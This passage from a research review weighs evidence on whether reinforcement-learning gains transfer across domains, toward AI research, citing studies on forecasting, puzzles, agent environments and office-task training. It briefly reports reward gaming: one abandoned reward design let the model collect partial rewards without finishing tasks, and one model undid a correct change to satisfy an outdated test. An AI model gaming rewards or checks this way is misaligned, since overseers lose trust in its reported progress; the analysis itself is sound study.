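| None (original model) | 25.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 |
| Machine learning | 31.4 | 41.2 | 31.2 |
| Medicine | 29.8 | 45.0 | 32.1 |
| Preprints | (omitted) | 40.9 | 30.6 |

The omitted cell's published figure is identical to the preprint score, probably because of a copying error. Transfer was again stronger in one direction than in the other. Medical training improved plans for machine-learning research about 70% as much as machine-learning training did, while machine-learning training improved medical plans only about 30% as much as medical training did.

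The graders disagreed when they compared whole plans instead of checking rubric items. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the trained model's plan for fewer than 30% of the medical and preprint goals, while the other two graders usually preferred it. Claude's preferences had matched the experts' poorly on machine learning, so its disagreement is weaker evidence, but no experts checked the plans in other fields. The improvement that carried over to these fields may be mostly a tendency to write thorough, specific plans.

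Skill at forecasting experimental results seems to transfer less well to other fields. Mule and colleagues tested their models on 705 pairs from outside language processing, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The model that had scored 77.1% on language benchmarks scored 45.7%, and the best version scored 49.1%. Consistent guessing could produce similar scores. The new test was also harder because it included methods with nearly equal results, and GPT-5's score fell by 15 points as well. Harder questions may therefore explain about half of the trained model's fall.

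These results on transfer between sciences make it more plausible that a model can learn some judgement in a general form, but they do not show that it could learn that judgement from office tasks. Medicine and machine learning differ in their facts, but researchers in both fields propose explanations, choose comparisons and try to rule out other causes. An agent that recommends which software subscriptions to cancel does little of this.

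General training may already provide some of the ability to judge research ideas. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main citation test without special training, about the same as Tong and colleagues' trained model. But the test papers date from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-5.4 may have learned which of them became well known. Its score also doesn't separate the effect of commercial training from that of pretraining.

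Researchers could use forecasting pairs to separate these causes without running new experiments. They could give Wen and colleagues' 1,585 test pairs to a model trained on office work and to a copy without that training. A gap of about 3.6 percentage points between their scores would be twice its standard error. Since models not trained on forecasting can score near 50% on this test, researchers should also train both copies on the 6,000 forecasting pairs and see whether the office-trained copy needs fewer of them.

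### Comparing models with research communities

Choosing between two ideas is much easier than coming up with a good one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The agents, which ran on six models, wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and the researchers compared these with papers that people in the same areas published between January and August 2026. A language model summarised the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan of each proposal and paper, and another model checked which of these parts matched between them.

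Human researchers often disagree about what to do next, so Zhong and colleagues also measured how often the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26% of that human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They came closer on what to study than on how to study it. For two of the six models, the table shows the percentage of 2026 papers on automated research that had a match for each part when each agent received a topic.

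| Source of the matching ideas | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 19.1 | 38.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.3 | 14.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Zhong and colleagues increased some sets from 300 proposals to as many as there were human papers, up to 17 times more, but the matching scores still levelled off well below the human level. Contamination does not seem to have inflated the scores, because the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer models, which might have seen some of the papers, reached 14%.

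Agreement with other researchers is a poor measure of an idea's merit. An agent would get no credit for an excellent idea that nobody else had. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers rated its ideas lowest in quality, perhaps because vague proposals are easier to match. The 2026 authors could also read one another's early work, while the agents only had literature up to December 2025.

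For this reason, Zhong and colleagues also asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 192 documents, half of them the agents' proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lower on expected success than proposals that matched one, so the agents' unusual ideas were generally not good ideas that researchers had missed.

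The gap in expected success is probably real but may be exaggerated. Reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which could have influenced their ratings. The human papers also described ideas that had already held up in experiments, while the proposals were untested. The comparison included none of the leading AI companies' flagship models, and the best of the six models scored 46.9 points overall, close to the papers' 49.5.

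Trehan and Chopra studied a narrower decision, choosing what a project should do next. They took 80 pairs of options from 19 recent machine-learning papers. Each question gave a project's goal and results so far, then offered two directions, one recommended by the project's own authors and a plausible one from a similar paper. For example, one project had trained agents to search biomedical papers. The options were to give the agents tools for following citations, which the project's authors recommended, or to let human experts approve the agents' decisions.

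Eight models not trained for the task chose the authors' direction in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, regardless of the order in which the two options were presented. They consistently preferred the other direction in 15% to 36% of pairs, and rewording the question usually did not change this preference. When they disagreed with the authors, the models often favoured scaling up a method or applying it more widely.

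In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, which makes a match easier. Scored the same way, the best model would have matched the authors at least 74% of the time, although on a larger set of questions. The models are therefore not clearly worse than people at this task. The papers appeared after the models' stated training cutoffs, so the models probably did not match the authors by remembering the papers. But authors do not always know which direction is best, and nobody pursued both directions to compare the results.

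### Why a good judge can be a poor proposer

Training explains part of the difference between these studies' results. Wen and colleagues' system forecast well only after training on thousands of past results, while the agents in *IdeaTaste* had no such training. The forecasting models also only had to recognise the better of two ideas, whereas an agent writing a proposal has to find a good approach among a vast number of possible ones, without a list that is sure to include one.

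A simple calculation shows how far a judge could improve a proposer. Suppose that the true quality of a model's ideas and the judge's scores for them both follow bell curves, with correlation ρ. The judge then picks the better of two random ideas with probability

*a* = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 64% corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.4, and 77% to about 0.75. If the model writes 100 ideas, the one the judge scores highest will on average be about 2.5ρ standard deviations better than the model's typical idea, or about 1.0 standard deviation at 64% accuracy and 1.9 at 77%. This gain is useful, but it is relative to the model's own ideas. If the proposals almost never include the approaches that work best, as the results for approaches and research plans suggest, a better judge can do little to help.

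Real choices are also harder than many test pairs, because researchers seldom need help choosing between an obviously strong idea and an obviously weak one. Tong and colleagues' main test included only pairs of papers whose citation counts differed by at least 32 and at least a factor of two. In Mule and colleagues' study, accuracy was 85.6% on pairs with a moderate gap in results but 70.9% on pairs with a small one.

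Running a research programme requires more than choosing the idea most likely to succeed. Suppose a team needs one success and has two ideas. One has a 60% chance of working and takes 20 days to test, while the other has a 20% chance and takes one day. If the team tests the quick idea first, and the slow one only if the quick one fails, it will spend an average of 17 days, compared with 20.4 days in the opposite order. Training a model only to pick the idea more likely to succeed does not reward it for taking testing time into account.

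The ideas in forecasting tests are also unusually complete. Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues had models summarise each method from a finished paper, after its authors had fixed many of the problems. A researcher starting a project has only a rough idea, and may change or abandon it after seeing the first results. Trehan and Chopra include a project's early results, but each of their questions covers only one choice. Agents that run experiments have to make such choices repeatedly, and have often made them badly.

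If an AI company's records of its failed and successful experiments include dates and costs, they could help train a model to decide when to test an idea and when to drop it.

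## Experiments that train on one subject and test on others

In the studies of research judgement, skills transferred unevenly from one science to another. Many more experiments have tested transfer between subjects such as mathematics, coding, logic puzzles and online shopping. In most of them, researchers use RL to train each copy of a model on a different subject, then test every copy on every subject. None of the tests covers AI research, but the results show how much training on one subject tends to improve performance on others, how often it worsens it, and which subjects need their own data.

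Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this experiment in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had only been pretrained. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Further training | Mathematics tests | Coding tests | Puzzle tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
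| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |

Scores in each subject rose most after training on that subject. Mathematics training raised the puzzle score by 13 points, about a quarter of the gain from puzzle training. Puzzle training improved scores in both mathematics and code, but training on either of those two lowered the score in the other by about 3 points.

Some of this apparent transfer is probably just the model learning to answer in the right format. One of the two puzzle tests consists of logic grids, where the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The pretrained model scored 0.3% on them, and code training raised this to 31.2%. But a version of the same model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions scored 31.5% before code training and 32.1% after it. So code training may have taught the pretrained model little about logic grids beyond how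 to give an answer the grader could read.

The wording of the prompt can have an even larger effect. After puzzle training, the instruction-following version solved 73.2% of a standard set of mathematics problems when the prompt used the same template as in training, but only 1.8% when it used Qwen's usual template. Someone who saw only the second score could wrongly conclude that puzzle training had removed the model's ability to do mathematics.

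### Mathematics and code against law and finance

Mathematics and coding problems usually have checkable answers and a strict sequence of steps, while questions in law, finance and medicine depend more on facts and interpretation. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well gains from RL carry over between these groups. It compared 18 released models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, to their pre-RL versions on 16 tests. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

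Four models account for most of the second average. Three lost more than 20 points outside their subjects and one gained 24. Without those four, the average change is a loss of 0.3 points. Eight of the 18 models also got worse in their own subjects, so some of the losses elsewhere may be due to poor training.

The difference between the two groups of subjects is clearer. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on questions about law, finance, medicine and similar subjects.

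Released models differ in many ways besides their training subjects, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on coding and one on knowledge questions. The mathematics copy also improved at coding, but it and the coding copy both got worse at the knowledge questions. The knowledge copy improved at mathematics and stayed about level at coding.

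The third copy's result is encouraging for commercial training, since office work is more like law and finance than like a mathematics contest. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills that structured problems require. However, this copy got worse at knowledge questions, the kind it was trained on, so its result in mathematics is hard to explain as the transfer of a skill that training had improved.

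The two studies differ on whether mathematics training helps with coding. This may be because Hu and colleagues started with a model that had already learned long reasoning from a larger model. The choice of mathematics problems matters too. When Li and colleagues trained the pretrained model only on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, its average coding score fell from 67.5% to 29.6%, while the instruction-following version's score fell only from 72.9% to 70.5%.

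Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at a much wider range of sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the models' error fell with training according to

log *L* = −*k*(*N*) · log *D* + *E*(*N*), where *k*(*N*) = *K* / (1 + *N*₀/*N*)

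Here *L* is the share of problems the model gets wrong, *D* is the amount of training data, *N* is the number of weights and *E*(*N*) is a constant for each size. One fit to models that had only been pretrained gave *K* = 0.163 and *N*₀ = 17 billion. By this formula, ten times as much data reduces a 7-billion-weight model's error by about 10% and a 72-billion-weight model's error by about 26%.

Outside mathematics, the same training left scores on coding and science questions roughly flat at every model size, and some of the larger models, especially those with 14 billion weights, got worse at logic grids. Mathematics training also lowered the logic-grid score of Li and colleagues' instruction-following model, from 31.5% to 24.6%, but raised its score on puzzles about who is telling the truth from 10.1% to 26.9%.

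Tan and colleagues also found that, when the total amount of training was fixed, models that saw each problem up to 25 times did about as well as models that saw more problems fewer times, although 100 repetitions caused overfitting. If research tasks worked the same way, a company could train a model about as well with 1,700 tasks used 25 times each as with 42,500 used once each. This would save experts' time but not computing, because the model would still have to make the same number of attempts.

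### Which subjects gain from other training

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 3,000 examples from each of six subjects. The copies improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but they improved substantially at logic, reading tables or simulation (predicting a program's output) only after training on that same subject.

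Cheng, Hao and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining, which includes far more text about mathematics, code and science. The model already has the knowledge, and RL in another subject makes the model more likely to use that knowledge. For AI research, this fits the prediction that commercial training should help more with debugging, which people have written about at length, than with research taste.

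Difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Even in mathematics and code, scores on the harder tests improved less from training on other subjects, and some of the logic and simulation tests were among the hardest. Much of AI research is both difficult and rare in pretraining data, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer. In a separate comparison, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The second copy did better on a set of contest problems (58.4% against 52.1%) but worse on a basic coding test (73.1% against 82.3%). Companies that start training on harder tasks should therefore check whether their models get worse at simpler tasks in other subjects.

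### Agents that act in environments

AI research is more like an agent's work than an exam, because each step depends on the result of the last. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights in five text-based environments. In WebShop, the agent shops for a product that fits a description; in SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine; in TextCraft, it crafts items as in Minecraft; in ALFWorld, it does household chores; and in BabyAI, it moves around a grid. The table shows the larger model's scores in percent.

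| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, a copy gained 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in each of the others. Fifteen of the 20 results outside the training environment are gains, but more than half of the total gain in those 20 results is on BabyAI, where training in any of the other environments helped. Without the BabyAI tests, the average gain outside the training environment is 1.7 points.

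Transcripts explain the largest gain and the largest loss. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search box. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for key details and pick them out of long pages, which raised its WebShop score by 18 points. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent trained there came to depend on the list. On WebShop, it often failed to choose valid actions, and its score fell by 18 points. Commercial training could create similar habits. For example, an agent that always works from a company's checklist may do badly on a research project that has none.

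Skills carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

The agents' mistakes suggest that even skills that sound general can be tied to one environment. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failures of trained agents by cause. Losing track of earlier information caused 4.3% of WebShop failures when the agent had trained on WebShop and 21.9% when it had trained elsewhere. Sticking to a first idea despite evidence against it caused more than 10% of failures in every setting, so training had not made the agents reliable at checking their work.

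Xi and colleagues also trained agents on environments in sequence, as a company would if it added research training to a commercially trained model. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, compared with 80.9% for one trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. The WebShop training added little to the final TextCraft score, but it might still have reduced the number of TextCraft tasks the agent needed. If research tasks are scarce, that would be more useful than a higher score.

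### Why some training does less harm

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, an experiment from January 2026, found losses where Xi and colleagues mostly found gains. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). In the main comparison, the model learned from demonstrations and then trained by RL in one of the four environments. All 12 scores in the other three environments fell.

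| Training environment | Gain there (points) | Average loss in the other three (points) | Characters of text per step | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | 6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |

The studies may disagree because they started with different models. The Llama model had been trained on demonstrations from every environment except Sokoban, so it could already do basic things such as give a valid command. The Qwen2.5 models had no such preparation, so training in one environment could teach them basics that helped in the others. The leading commercial models have had far more preparation than either, so further training in one narrow environment may help them little elsewhere.

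The losses were smallest after training in environments where the agent had to read a lot of text at each step and make long plans. Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban's abstract grid did less harm than training on ALFWorld's household chores. But four environments are too few to establish this pattern, and SciWorld may have done little harm because the agent learned little there. Longer training in SciWorld raised the gain there to 41.8 points and the average loss elsewhere to 4.0 points. That loss is still smaller than the loss from ALFWorld, but the increase shows that the amount of training also matters.

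The researchers tested the first part of the explanation more directly by adding irrelevant details to the environments in half of the attempts, such as a household monitor displaying a shopping page. This reduced the average loss from 4.7 points to 0.3 for WebShop training, from 6.7 to 5.5 for ALFWorld, and from 3.7 to 2.5 for Sokoban. Learning to ignore distractions therefore seems to carry over, and many commercial tasks already offer practice at it.

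Written reasoning also helped preserve other skills. After training on ALFWorld, a model that reasoned step by step solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks, while a model trained to act without reasoning solved 1.0%. Both had learned ALFWorld well, so a company that tested only on the training environment could miss the loss of other skills.

Demonstrations protected the skills they covered but left others more vulnerable. Sokoban training cut the WebShop success rate by 56% in a model that had not seen the demonstrations, but by only 11% in one that had. The demonstrations did not cover Sokoban, and WebShop training cut the demonstration-trained model's Sokoban success rate by 36% while raising the other model's by 2%. A company might therefore protect research skills by showing the model some research demonstrations before commercial RL. Research taste would be the hardest skill to protect this way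 because it has the fewest demonstrations.

### Learning to use a computer

Gains can be much broader when training teaches a way of working that helps with many subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave models a virtual computer for running programs and opening files. They trained the models by RL on general reading tasks drawn from encyclopedias, fiction, news and exams. The documents were in files, often alongside irrelevant ones, so the models had to look for what they needed.

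They then compared this with other training data, using copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The table shows each copy's scores, in percent, when it could use the computer. The first column of scores averages results in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and following instructions. The second gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

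| Training data | Average of six subjects | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 11.2 |
| Software engineering | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Mathematics | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| Reading tasks, documents in the prompt | 31.4 | 16.2 |
| Reading tasks, documents in files | 36.1 | 12.8 |

The reading tasks did not target any of the tests, yet they raised the six-subject average by 10 points when the model had to find the documents itself and by 5.4 points when the prompt contained them. Having to explore the computer therefore accounted for nearly half of the larger gain.

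Part of the improvement came from correcting the model's poor use of the computer. Before training, the model solved 46.0% of the mathematics problems without a computer but only 32.5% with one, because it took many turns and accomplished little. After training on the reading tasks with files, it solved 53.3% with the computer. That is a gain of about 21 points over the untrained model's score with the computer, but only about 7 over its score without one.

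Qwen3-Coder, a more capable model with 30 billion weights, already used the computer well and had less to learn. After the same training, it gained 12 points on long documents. Its scores in the other five subjects rose or fell by less than 3 points, and its SWE-bench score rose from 45.0% to 48.0%.

Training on software engineering, the commercial work closest to AI research, barely changed the smaller model's average score across six subjects. The tests did not include machine learning, where coding practice would have been more useful. Still, if the training had taught the model general habits of planning and checking, its scores in physics or chemistry should have risen, but both fell slightly.

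The reading tasks may have taught such a habit. After that training, the 4-billion-weight model used phrases such as "let's verify" about 37 times per answer, up from 20, even without a computer. However, Cheng, Huang and colleagues counted these phrases automatically, and a model can write that it is checking an answer without finding any errors.

### Whether RL adds skills or brings them out

If reading tasks improve a model's chemistry, the chemistry must have come from somewhere else. One view is that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities and RL mainly makes it use them more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this with a score called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability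 *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2% before RL. Training raises its chance on the first to 50% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 3.5% to 25%. With 100 attempts at each, where one success is enough, the untrained model averages 93% and the trained model only 50%, because it never solves the second problem. In this example, RL has made the model more reliable on the first problem without teaching it to solve anything new, and has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

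Yue and colleagues found that RL did not improve pass@*k* when *k* was large, and concluded that it was not creating fundamentally new reasoning abilities. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite experiments that support this view, in which models improved at mathematics after RL with random or incorrect rewards, or after training on a single example. These effects are often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. Most of the experiments in this section used Qwen models, which is a reason for caution about transfer to mathematics, because a gain might have appeared after almost any training.

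Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found results that do not fit the view. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 92,000 examples from all six subjects. On a mathematics contest, the untrained 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the untrained 32-billion-weight model never caught up. On logic grids, RL expanded the range of problems that both sizes could solve. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, and choosing words more randomly recovered some of the lost range. Pass@*k* therefore measures variety as well as ability.

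The result on logic grids is weaker evidence than it looks, because models with only pretraining often fail to answer these puzzles in the right format. Extra attempts help little if the model always makes the same formatting mistake. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed well ahead of their starting models, but the test allowed only 16 attempts, too few to reveal a crossover at 64. There is also evidence that models given much longer RL training can find strategies that their starting models do not find even with many attempts.

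Both views suggest that commercial training is unlikely to teach research skills that are rare in pretraining text. If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, commercial training cannot bring out research taste that pretraining never supplied. If RL does add new skills, the clearest examples so far are in subjects the model practised directly, so companies would still need research tasks to teach research taste.

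Bringing out existing abilities could still save a lot of money. An attempt that uses 3,000 GPU-hours costs about $8,850 at $2.95 per GPU-hour. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs an average of 20 attempts per success, which cost $177,000. If training raises its success rate to 50%, it needs an average of two, which cost $17,700. A company paying for each attempt cares much more about whether the model succeeds in the first few than whether it could succeed within a hundred.

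### Larger models and broader training

These experiments used models with at most 72 billion weights, mostly from families released in 2024 and 2025. Results on how model size affects transfer are mixed and show no clear trend to extrapolate to the strongest models of late 2026. Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in the subjects they were trained on, without a matching improvement in other subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found similar patterns of transfer at 7 billion and 32 billion weights, while OpenAI's 2021 experiments on pretraining found more transfer in larger models.

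The strongest models already follow instructions, use tools and search well, so they should gain less from training in these basic skills than many of the small models in these experiments did. They may also be better at applying what they learn to unfamiliar settings, but none of these experiments tests that.

AI companies also don't train on one subject at a time, and mixing subjects prevents some of the harm. When Li and colleagues trained the pretrained model on mathematics and puzzles together, its coding score fell by 23 points. Adding code to the mixture prevented this drop and produced the best overall average of any combination. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a copy trained on all six subjects roughly matched or outperformed the single-subject copies, though it had six times as many examples in total.

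A broader mixture may also change what a model learns. Surge AI suggests that varied tasks favour general skills over tricks. If so, an agent trained in thousands of environments should not depend on a list of actions the way the BabyAI agent did. The experiments that compared subjects or environments one by one used at most six, so they could not show whether transfer grows as variety increases to thousands of environments.

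For models trained on such mixtures, removing one kind of work makes more sense than training on it alone. A company could train one copy on its full mixture and another without office tasks, adding other kinds of tasks to keep the amount of training equal. If the first copy did better at AI research, the office tasks would have helped more than the tasks that replaced them.

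## Experiments that train agents on office, customer-support and software work

Surge AI published three experiments in 2026 that come closer to testing commercial training. In each, the researchers trained an open-weight model on tasks that imitate paid work, then tested it on benchmarks mostly built by other groups. Teams at Amazon and Alibaba each reported a related experiment in September. None of the five experiments was designed to measure AI research, but three tested models on software engineering, which is a large part of it.

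### A simulated support company

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, where the model works as a customer-support agent. The shop has more than 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and promotions, and the agent has 23 tools for searching and changing them. One task asks the agent to check whether the parts in an order fit together, recommend replacements and work out the new total. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and another model checked the agent's final answer against it. The reward was the share of items the answer satisfied.

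The environment includes pitfalls also found in real company software. For example, the order search returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for every November order of a product, it received ten, the earliest from 18 November, and treated them as the full list. A researcher who averaged a half-loaded results file would make the same mistake.

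They trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with 357 billion weights, for one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. On 150 held-out tasks, the share in which the model satisfied the whole checklist rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Scores also rose on outside benchmarks:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling one software function correctly | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| Calling several functions at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
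| Customer service for a different shop (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Long tasks across 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The largest gain, on τ²-Bench Retail, is the least surprising because that test involves nearly the same job as the training. Toolathlon differs more, since its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The model attempted the full set three times, and its 6.8-point gain is well above the variation between runs.

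Much of the Toolathlon gain came from solving tasks more consistently. After training, the model solved 38 tasks in at least one of three runs, up from 32, and 19 tasks in all three, up from 10. This fits the view that RL mainly makes a model use its existing abilities more often. The trained model also averaged 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9, perhaps because it looked for more information before answering.

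Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the realism, variety and quality of the environment. They did not train a second copy of the model on a cruder version, so their results do not show whether those properties mattered.

### Office tasks, with a test on software

For the office-work experiment, Ritchie and colleagues used 363 training tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, slides, scheduling and web research, but no software engineering. The starting model was Qwen3.5 with 122 billion weights. With four attempts at each task, it fully passed only 16.8% of the tasks at least once, so RL with a pass-or-fail reward would have taught it very little.

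The researchers therefore began by having Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, demonstrate the training tasks. They trained Qwen3.5 to imitate 3,000 of the attempts that scored above 0.9. They then trained Qwen3.5 on the same 363 tasks with RL, giving it eight attempts at each task and partial credit for every criterion it met.

The reward also had an effort floor, which the team sets out in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. An attempt that met less than half of the criteria received at least

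*e* = 0.05 × min(*c*, 6) + 0.05*f* + 0.05*v*

Here *c* is the number of tool calls, *f* is 1 if the attempt ended normally and 0 otherwise, and *v* is 1 if the model used more than three different tools and 0 otherwise. The reward was *s*, the share of criteria met, when *s* was at least 0.5, and the larger of *s* and *e* when *s* was below 0.5.

An attempt that made two calls to one tool, ended normally and met no criteria would earn 0.15. An attempt that made ten calls to four tools, ended normally and met one criterion in ten would earn 0.40. The difference teaches the model to keep working. But an attempt with the same effort that met three criteria in ten would also earn 0.40, so the floor leaves some real progress unrewarded. Once the model has learned to make that much effort, it can earn more only by meeting more than 40% of the criteria.

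An earlier reward design scored parts of each attempt, but the researchers abandoned it because the model learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task.

The table shows the share of each test that the model passed before and after both stages.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 |
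| BFCL-V4 (function calling) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The SWE-Bench Pro result matters most because the benchmark's subject is furthest from the training tasks and it has 731 problems. The model solved about 42 more of them, a gain of roughly 2.6 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The Terminal-Bench gain is two or three tasks out of 89 and could easily be chance.

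The Toolathlon gain is weaker evidence of transfer than its size suggests. The training included no Toolathlon tasks, but it reused some of Toolathlon's tools and their input formats. The team had also looked at Toolathlon scores when choosing the starting model and the teacher.

Ritchie and colleagues list 77 SWE-Bench Pro problems that only the trained model solved, but its net gain was 42, so it must have failed about 35 that the original model solved. These counts are approximate and may come from different runs, since the researchers also list 12 newly solved tasks among the 40 held-out ones, where the trained model's score corresponds to only 11 passes.

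A second pass through the 363 tasks brought no improvement, and performance fell further in a third. Tan and colleagues were able to reuse mathematics problems up to 25 times, so a company may need many more long office tasks than short problems with a single answer.

### How the office-trained model worked differently

Ritchie and colleagues compared the two models' attempts at the same task to find out what had changed. Claude Opus 4.8 traced each failure to the point where it began, and the researchers checked its reports against the transcripts before using a case. The team found similar mistakes in office work and software, and the trained model avoided them in both.

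| Skill | Original model's mistake in office or tool work | Original model's mistake in software |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the right goal | Divided clicks by store views to get a conversion rate, saw results above 100% and carried on | Rewrote a filtering feature although the project already had working code for it |
| Gathering facts | Discarded spreadsheet values because the cells contained formulas | Missed the project's own validation code and wrote a faulty substitute that made 19 tests fail |
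| Keeping to the goal | Chose a course it had already ruled out, while fixing an overloaded semester | Undid a correct change to satisfy an outdated test |
| Checking results | Treated a partial list of 44 books as a complete catalogue | Confirmed that new functions existed, but not that other code had stopped using the old ones |

The catalogue mistake resembles GPT-5.2's error with the November orders. The original model reread its own 44-book file and concluded it was complete. The trained model compared two views of the source spreadsheet and found the same 347 authors in both before continuing. In the software case, the trained model searched for remaining uses of the old functions, updated them and ran a check for type errors.

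These examples illustrate the change but do not show how common it was, because the researchers chose clear cases from tasks that only the trained model had solved. Measurements over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro problems are better evidence:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| How far into the attempt the first test came | 70.8% | 62.0% |
| Retrieved text that the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
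| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Attempts that passed a test and then made further edits | 5.9% | 12.9% |

Nearly twice as many attempts included a formal test, meaning a command that runs standard testing software, although no office task involved software testing and the reward did not include it. This is the clearest sign that a habit of checking carried over from one kind of work to another. The model also reread less and wrote much shorter changes.

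But testing more often did not usually lead to success. About 262 more attempts included a formal test, and only 42 more succeeded. Most of the increase in the last row of the table reflects more testing, though Ritchie and colleagues also interpret it as a sign that the model used tests to guide its work. Among attempts that ran a test, the share that passed one and then continued editing rose only from about 16% to 18%.

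### Other explanations for the software gain

The model may have learned its new habits from Kimi K2.6's demonstrations rather than from practising office work. If Kimi already checked its work carefully, imitating 3,000 of its successful attempts could have taught the model to do the same. Kimi may also be better at programming. Its successor for coding, Kimi K2.7 Code, scores 60.1% on SWE-Bench Pro without any of Surge AI's training, compared with Qwen3.5's 20.5%. The researchers tested the model only after both imitation and RL, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

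If the gain came mostly from imitation, a company that already has the best available model would have no stronger model to imitate, but it could still benefit if the gain came from RL on office tasks.

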